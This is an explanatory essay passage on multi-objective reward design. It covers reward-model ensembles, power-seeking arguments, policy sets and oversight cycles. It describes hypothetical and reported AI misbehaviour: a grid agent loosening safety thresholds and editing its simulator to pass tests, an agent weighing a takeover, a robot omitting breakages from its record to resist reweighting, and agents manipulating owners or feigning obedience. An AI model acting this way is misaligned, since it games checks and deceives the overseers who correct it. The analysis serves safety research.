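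In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid, and its objective has two separate measures, the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The safety tests would have caught the problem with counting power cuts, but the agent could change both measures.

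### Several measures of the same goal

A robot's delivery score cannot reveal an error in detecting collisions with furniture, but a second bump sensor might. Language model developers apply this idea by using an ensemble, a group of reward models that all estimate the same thing. A bad answer then gets a high combined score only if several of the models overrate it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble selected the best. The selected answers were up to about 30% better than those a single reward model selected, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With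 wrong labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score did not. Taking the lowest score works here as long as at least one of the models does not overrate the answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less encouraging results with preference data from people in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared summaries selected by reward models with summaries from the starting model. Those selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in the last stage of training, and 90% with five that differed from the beginning of training. Using an ensemble's lowest score generally worked less well than using its average.

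Some errors survived because all five reward models shared them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made summaries short and vague. The researchers suggest that the reward models all share the same errors on text that is far from anything in their training data, and that training pushes the language model towards such text.

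More recent work has confirmed that shared errors are the main limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluating model judged its answer correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model filled its answers with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. With one evaluator, showing it the true answer for 1% of the problems greatly reduced the effect.

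Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth

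k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this comes to 2.18, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs, but the pattern was similar on other tasks.

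Disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error that they all share. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by the same amount. Their scores are then the same as those accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so designers need outside evidence of quality.

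They also calculate how much an ensemble of judges helps when an answer is selected from K candidates. If the errors are roughly normally distributed and the judges' averaged error has variance v, the selected answer is overrated on average by at most √(2v·ln K), apart from any constant offset. Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other judge's.

| Judges | Variance of the averaged error | Limit for 32 answers | Limit for 1,000 answers |
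|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |

In this example, searching 1,000 answers instead of 32 cancels the benefit of even an unlimited panel.

Afrin and Shihab tested six ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very weak model. Choosing answers by their average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and choosing by their lowest score did so for 10.8%. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for 36.7%. No rule did reliably better than the average, but the test was too small to detect modest differences.

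Separate scores for different qualities can also make a reward model more robust. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined an ordinary reward model with one that scored attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. On prompts unlike the training prompts, the combination resisted over-optimisation better than two earlier methods. But it was worse than an ordinary reward model alone at selecting the best of many answers, because the attribute scores were inaccurate.

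Zhang and colleagues then trained a single network to produce both kinds of score, which worked better than every alternative. Using only this network's overall score did about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so the benefit came mainly from learning about several goals, not from keeping them separate when choosing an answer.

Developers can also stop pursuing a score before it becomes misleading. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one version of this method, based on earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues. Developers first let a model maximise the reward and note the reward level at which a more reliable measure stops improving. They then train a new model to reach that level and go no further. Finding the right level still requires an outside measure of quality.

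### Many goals and the drive for power

Some also argue that multi-goal designs weaken an agent's drive to gain power. The usual reason to expect this drive is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

An agent with several goals still has a reason to acquire more resources. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and its score on each goal is the square root of the units it devotes to that goal. With one goal, it scores 10, and doubling its resources would raise that to 14.1. With four goals, it divides the units equally and scores 5 on each, for a total of 20, and doubling its resources would raise the total to 28.3. The increase is 41% in both cases. Conflicts between the goals affect how the agent divides its resources, but having more resources lets it score higher on every goal. Being switched off would also lower its score on every goal,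 so the goals do not conflict over shutdown.

Supporters of multi-goal designs have a better argument if each goal's score has an upper limit. Suppose an agent has four goals, each scored from 0 to 1, and can get 0.95 on each by cooperating with people, for a total of 3.8. If it tried to seize control, it would get 1 on each goal if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. With a 90% chance of success, the attempt has an expected total of 3.6, so the agent cooperates. If the scores had no limit and success gave it 10 on each goal, the expected total would be 36, and the agent would try to seize control.

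The agent makes this choice because its goals are limited, so an agent with one limited goal would do the same. The protection also depends on the chance of success and on how well cooperation serves the agent's goals. With a 96% chance of success, the attempt is worth 3.84 and the agent makes it. If cooperation gave it only 0.5 on each goal, it would try at any chance above 50%. A limit is therefore least reliable for a very capable agent, or for one whose goals are going badly. An agent with limited goals may also gather resources to make sure that it stays at its targets, as in the earlier example of the paperclip fortress.

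Another argument for many goals is that some of them would conflict directly with taking power. An agent that cares about consent, privacy and people's control over their own lives would do badly on all three if it took over. Loosemore's proposal for thousands of weak constraints rests on the same hope. But the protection comes from the content of these goals. Ten more goals like deliveries would add no protection, and a single goal of respecting people's decisions might be enough if the agent gave it sufficient priority.

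A goal that counts side effects would be broader still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise an agent heavily for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. One score could then protect many things that nobody thought to list. Taking control of a company or a power grid changes a great deal, so the penalty would apply even if the designers had never imagined that plan.

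A side-effect score has to be accurate and carry enough weight. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a limited penalty, as it can a finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. A strict limit on side effects avoids this, but it would also stop the agent from curing a common disease, because the cure would change the world enormously. The score can also be too low, just as the care sensor missed scrapes at speed. An agent could cause such an error itself if it can influence how people measure its side effects, as the coding agent did with the simulator.

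## Inspecting and changing the trade-off after deployment

People often discover what they want from an agent only after watching it work, and what they want can change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that should move fast when they have plenty of energy and carefully when they are running low. If a robot has learned from one fixed total, changing the balance requires a new total and more training. In an online comment, Vamplew explains that such an agent cannot learn about any reward except the one it currently receives. An agent with separate scores can learn a policy for each trade-off in advance, and people can then switch between them.

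### Learning a set of policies

A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every weight that people might choose. It doesn't need a separate policy for each weight, because one policy is often best over a range of weights. One way to build the set is to train new policies only for the weights where they could help most.

Suppose the office robot has learned plan A, at (10, 0), and plan C, at (0, 10). The two plans tie at a weight of 0.5 on deliveries, where each totals 5, so the engineers train the robot at that weight next. If it finds a plan that scores (6, 6), the best total at that weight rises to 6, and the new plan ties with C at a weight of 0.4 and with A at 0.6. If training at those two weights finds nothing better, the set is complete. Plan B, at (4, 4), never enters the set because it doesn't have the highest total at any weight.

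A single network can also cover the whole set by taking the weights as an input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) describes such a network, trained to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. It had separate scores for safety, energy and the driver's time, all expressed in money, and chose among eight actions, such as changing lane or leaving a longer gap. Training took a million steps and focused on the weights where two policies tied. The researchers tested 500 weight settings on five trips each, and the truck's driving changed with the weights without any retraining.

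On an empty road, some settings made the truck so slow that it ran out of time before it arrived. The researchers counted only settings at which the truck never crashed, because a trip that ends in an early crash costs very little in energy and wages.

The same approach works for language models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one model, given the preferred trade-off in its prompt, performed about as well as separate models trained for each trade-off.

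Switching policies can still be expensive. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a government that buys military equipment over ten or fifteen years. Changing the plan can lead to financial penalties, retraining and a period with badly balanced forces, even if the new plan was ready in advance.

### Review and adjust

Vamplew and colleagues propose using such sets in a repeating cycle:

1. **Learn.** The agent computes a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs.
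2. **Select.** People, or the agent following their stated preferences, choose one policy.
3. **Execute.** The agent follows it.
4. **Review.** An overseer examines the results, either after an incident or at regular intervals.

What happens next depends on what went wrong.

| What the review finds | What people change |
|---|---|
| The agent made a trade-off that people do not want | They select another policy from the set |
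| A forecast was wrong, or the situation was too unfamiliar for a good forecast | They give the agent more training on the same goals |
| Something that people care about has no score | They add a goal, and the agent learns again |

Suppose the office robot breaks a glass door in the main corridor. Its weight on deliveries was 0.7, and its record shows these forecasts from just before the accident.

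| Plan | Deliveries | Care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor (chosen) | 9 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Back corridor | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Wait until the corridors are empty | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |

With a weight of w, the main corridor totals 4 + 5w and the back corridor always totals 7, so the choice would have changed at w = 0.6. If the owners think the forecasts were reasonable but would gladly give up two points of deliveries for three of care, they can lower the weight to 0.5, and the robot will take the back corridor without further training.

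If the owners find that the main corridor should have a care score of 1, the robot's forecast was wrong, not the weight. With the correct score, the main corridor totals 6.6 and the robot takes the back corridor even with the weight at 0.7. The robot needs more training, and lowering the weight would only hide the bad forecast. If the accident also ruined the contents of a parcel, which neither score covers, the owners need to add a third goal.

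If the record had only the last column, the owners could see that the main corridor scored half a point better, but not whether the robot had expected damage and accepted it or had not expected it. Hayes and colleagues make the same point using the example of a robot that destroys a vase. A single total might show that swerving would have been 3.451 points worse. Separate scores could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. People can then dispute that estimate, or accept it and decide that the risk to the dog was worth taking.

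This advantage comes from keeping separate estimates. The robot in the example maximises a weighted sum, so it is a single-utility agent, but its record is as informative as that of a robot with a floor or a priority order.

Separate scores may not be enough for people to notice a bad trade-off. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, showed 99 participants routes that a delivery robot proposed. Each participant had a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, and had to decide whether each proposed route was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the proposed route's separate scores. About half also saw up to three rejected routes, and how each was better and worse than the proposed one.

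The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times higher when participants saw the rejected routes as well as the scores. In the fitted model, a typical participant recognised a route planned with the wrong priorities about 44% of the time when shown only the scores, and about 75% of the time when also shown the rejected routes. Participants were about as confident when the robot's priorities were wrong as when they were right.

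### Whether policies with similar scores behave alike

The owners may assume that a small change in the scores means a small change in behaviour, and *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check this. The researchers record 50 runs of each policy in a set, and a neural network summarises the states and actions in each run as three numbers. Averaging these numbers across a policy's runs gives its position in a "behaviour space", where policies that act alike should be close together. The researchers then compare each policy's two nearest neighbours in that space with its two nearest by score.

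Two measures, continuity and trustworthiness, describe how closely similarity in policies' behaviour matches similarity in their scores. Both equal 1 for a perfect match. Continuity falls when policies with similar scores behave differently. Trustworthiness falls when policies that behave alike have very different scores.

| Test | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
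| Submarine, treasures to the left and right | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Running robot, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The left-right test was designed so that two policies can earn almost the same treasure in almost the same time while the submarine travels in opposite directions. The direction would matter if one side were hostile territory.

The hopping robot is more informative because nobody built a mismatch into it. Its overall figures are high, but a plot of neighbouring policies showed pairs with similar scores but very different behaviour. In videos of one such pair, one policy made the robot lunge forward with large movements, while the other kept it upright and moving smoothly. For the running robot, the differences within the selected pairs were hard to see.

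The method only finds pairs that people should inspect. Mone and colleagues stress that it cannot determine whether a difference matters. Its results also depend on how well the network summarises behaviour. In the test with treasures along one curve, neighbouring policies should all have been equally far apart, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. For the office robot, this kind of check could show that a slightly lower weight sends it through the first-aid room. The owners could then add a score for privacy.

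### How people choose among trade-offs

Few people can say how much weight a goal should get, so researchers have tested other ways to choose. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people set a target and a strict limit for each goal, see some options, and adjust. It also searches just outside those limits for better options the person might have missed.

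In one study, 21 online workers chose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. By the second round, the system had found better options when people set targets and limits than when they compared pairs or ranked every option, though both differences were only borderline significant. Participants trusted setting targets and limits more than the alternatives, but rated its mental effort at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.25 to 3.00 for the others. In a separate test, one expert used the method to plan radiation treatment for three past cancer patients. The plans scored 11% above the clinically approved ones on average, while plans chosen by the other methods scored about 20% below them.

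People also seem to value control for its own sake. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), 12 participants preferred to steer a design search together with the software, three preferred to lead it themselves, and three preferred to let the software lead. The software generally found the best sets of trade-offs when it led.

Asking for a change in plain language is easier still, but the system can misinterpret the request. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns requests into weights or limits for an optimiser. The model sometimes misread what the user wanted, so Ceyhan recommends letting users see and correct the resulting numbers. The main tests used a language model in place of a human user.

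### When the right trade-off is uncertain

An agent may face a situation for which nobody has chosen a trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. The AI system recognises an animal, but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. They want the system to detect that it is too uncertain to decide, ask a responsible person and, if nobody answers, shut down safely.

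Uncertainty about the weights matters only if it could change the choice. If the office robot estimates that its owners' weight is between 0.65 and 0.8, it should take the main corridor whichever value is right. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 includes the switching point of 0.6, so the robot would have a reason to ask its owners. The separate scores let the robot make this check, but a single-utility agent that is unsure of its utility could make it too.

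If the parrot flies straight at the production line, the system may not have time to ask or to shut down safely. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it must then act on its own judgement and report the decision for later review, which can improve only future decisions. Deferring also depends on the system recognising that the situation is new. If its camera classifies the parrot as loose packaging, the system may apply the wrong trade-off with high confidence.

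### Resistance to changed weights

An agent that judges the future by its present weights has a reason to keep them. If the owners lower the office robot's weight from 0.7 to 0.5, it will take the back corridor from then on. Judged by the 0.7 weight, that route scores half a point less each day, or 50 points less over 100 days. A robot that plans that far ahead and can influence its owners could gain by leaving breakages out of its record. An agent that maximises a single total would have the same reason to avoid retraining. A ready-made set of policies lets people make the change faster but does not remove the agent's motive to prevent it.

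One reply is that training need not give an agent a motive to influence the weights on its goals. In Pathare and colleagues' training method, the weights stay fixed during each trip, and the truck is rewarded only for how that trip goes under them. The algorithm chooses later weights partly by how well the policies have done so far, but the truck gets no reward for influencing that choice. This is reassuring for a system that only chooses lanes, but less so for an agent that understands people well enough to predict that they will change its weights.

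Designers could instead reward the agent by whatever weights are currently in force. The agent would then have no reason to resist a change of weights, but it might try to influence which ones people choose. In the corridor example, the best available total is 7 at a weight of 0.5 and 9 at a weight of 0 or 1, so the robot would gain by persuading its owners to care about only one of the two goals. A separate goal of deferring to people, as in Nayebi's design, could discourage the agent from both defending old weights and influencing new ones, if that goal had enough weight.

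### Who controls the weights

Visible weights can also be wrong, or chosen to benefit whoever sets them. A manager whose bonus depends on deliveries might raise the robot's delivery weight to 0.9. An engineer who writes a single combined reward makes the same kind of choice, and Hayes and colleagues object that this gives engineers a decision that belongs to others. Separate weights are easier for other people to check, but anyone with access can change them in seconds, without the delay and expense of retraining.

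*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a user's preference can affect how much force a humanoid robot applies, so a wrong setting can become a safety problem. One precaution is to set some limits that the weights cannot override. In Pathare and colleagues' truck, a fixed rule blocks any lane change when the gaps are too small. Without this rule, the researchers found fewer useful policies that avoided collisions.

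Sometimes no person sets the weights. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second neural network adjusts them while a four-legged robot carries its load. Engineers can still read the weights, but that does not give anyone control over them.

### Whether the scores drive the behaviour

An agent may not act on its scores, even if they are accurate. The truck's network forecasts scores in one part and chooses actions in another, so an engineer who reads the forecasts is not reading the numbers used to choose the lane. An agent with a single total can also forecast its score separately from choosing actions.

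A good result on one goal can also hide failure on another. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested a weighted-sum method for making a robot follow a requested route. At large weights, the robot's success rate returned to its original level because the robot had stopped following the request. The researchers could see this only because they measured agreement with the request separately.

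Engineers can change an agent's recorded weights to test whether they determine its choices. If the office robot's record is accurate, the robot should take the main corridor at a weight of 0.61 and the back corridor at 0.59. If its route stays the same, the record does not accurately describe how it chooses. Passing the test is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise tests and has a reason to look obedient.

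Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. But they argue that trying to oversee it is still better than not trying, and that separate goals would make such a system more transparent. Their cycle also allows the AI system to act as its own overseer, in which case a deceptive system could approve its own record.
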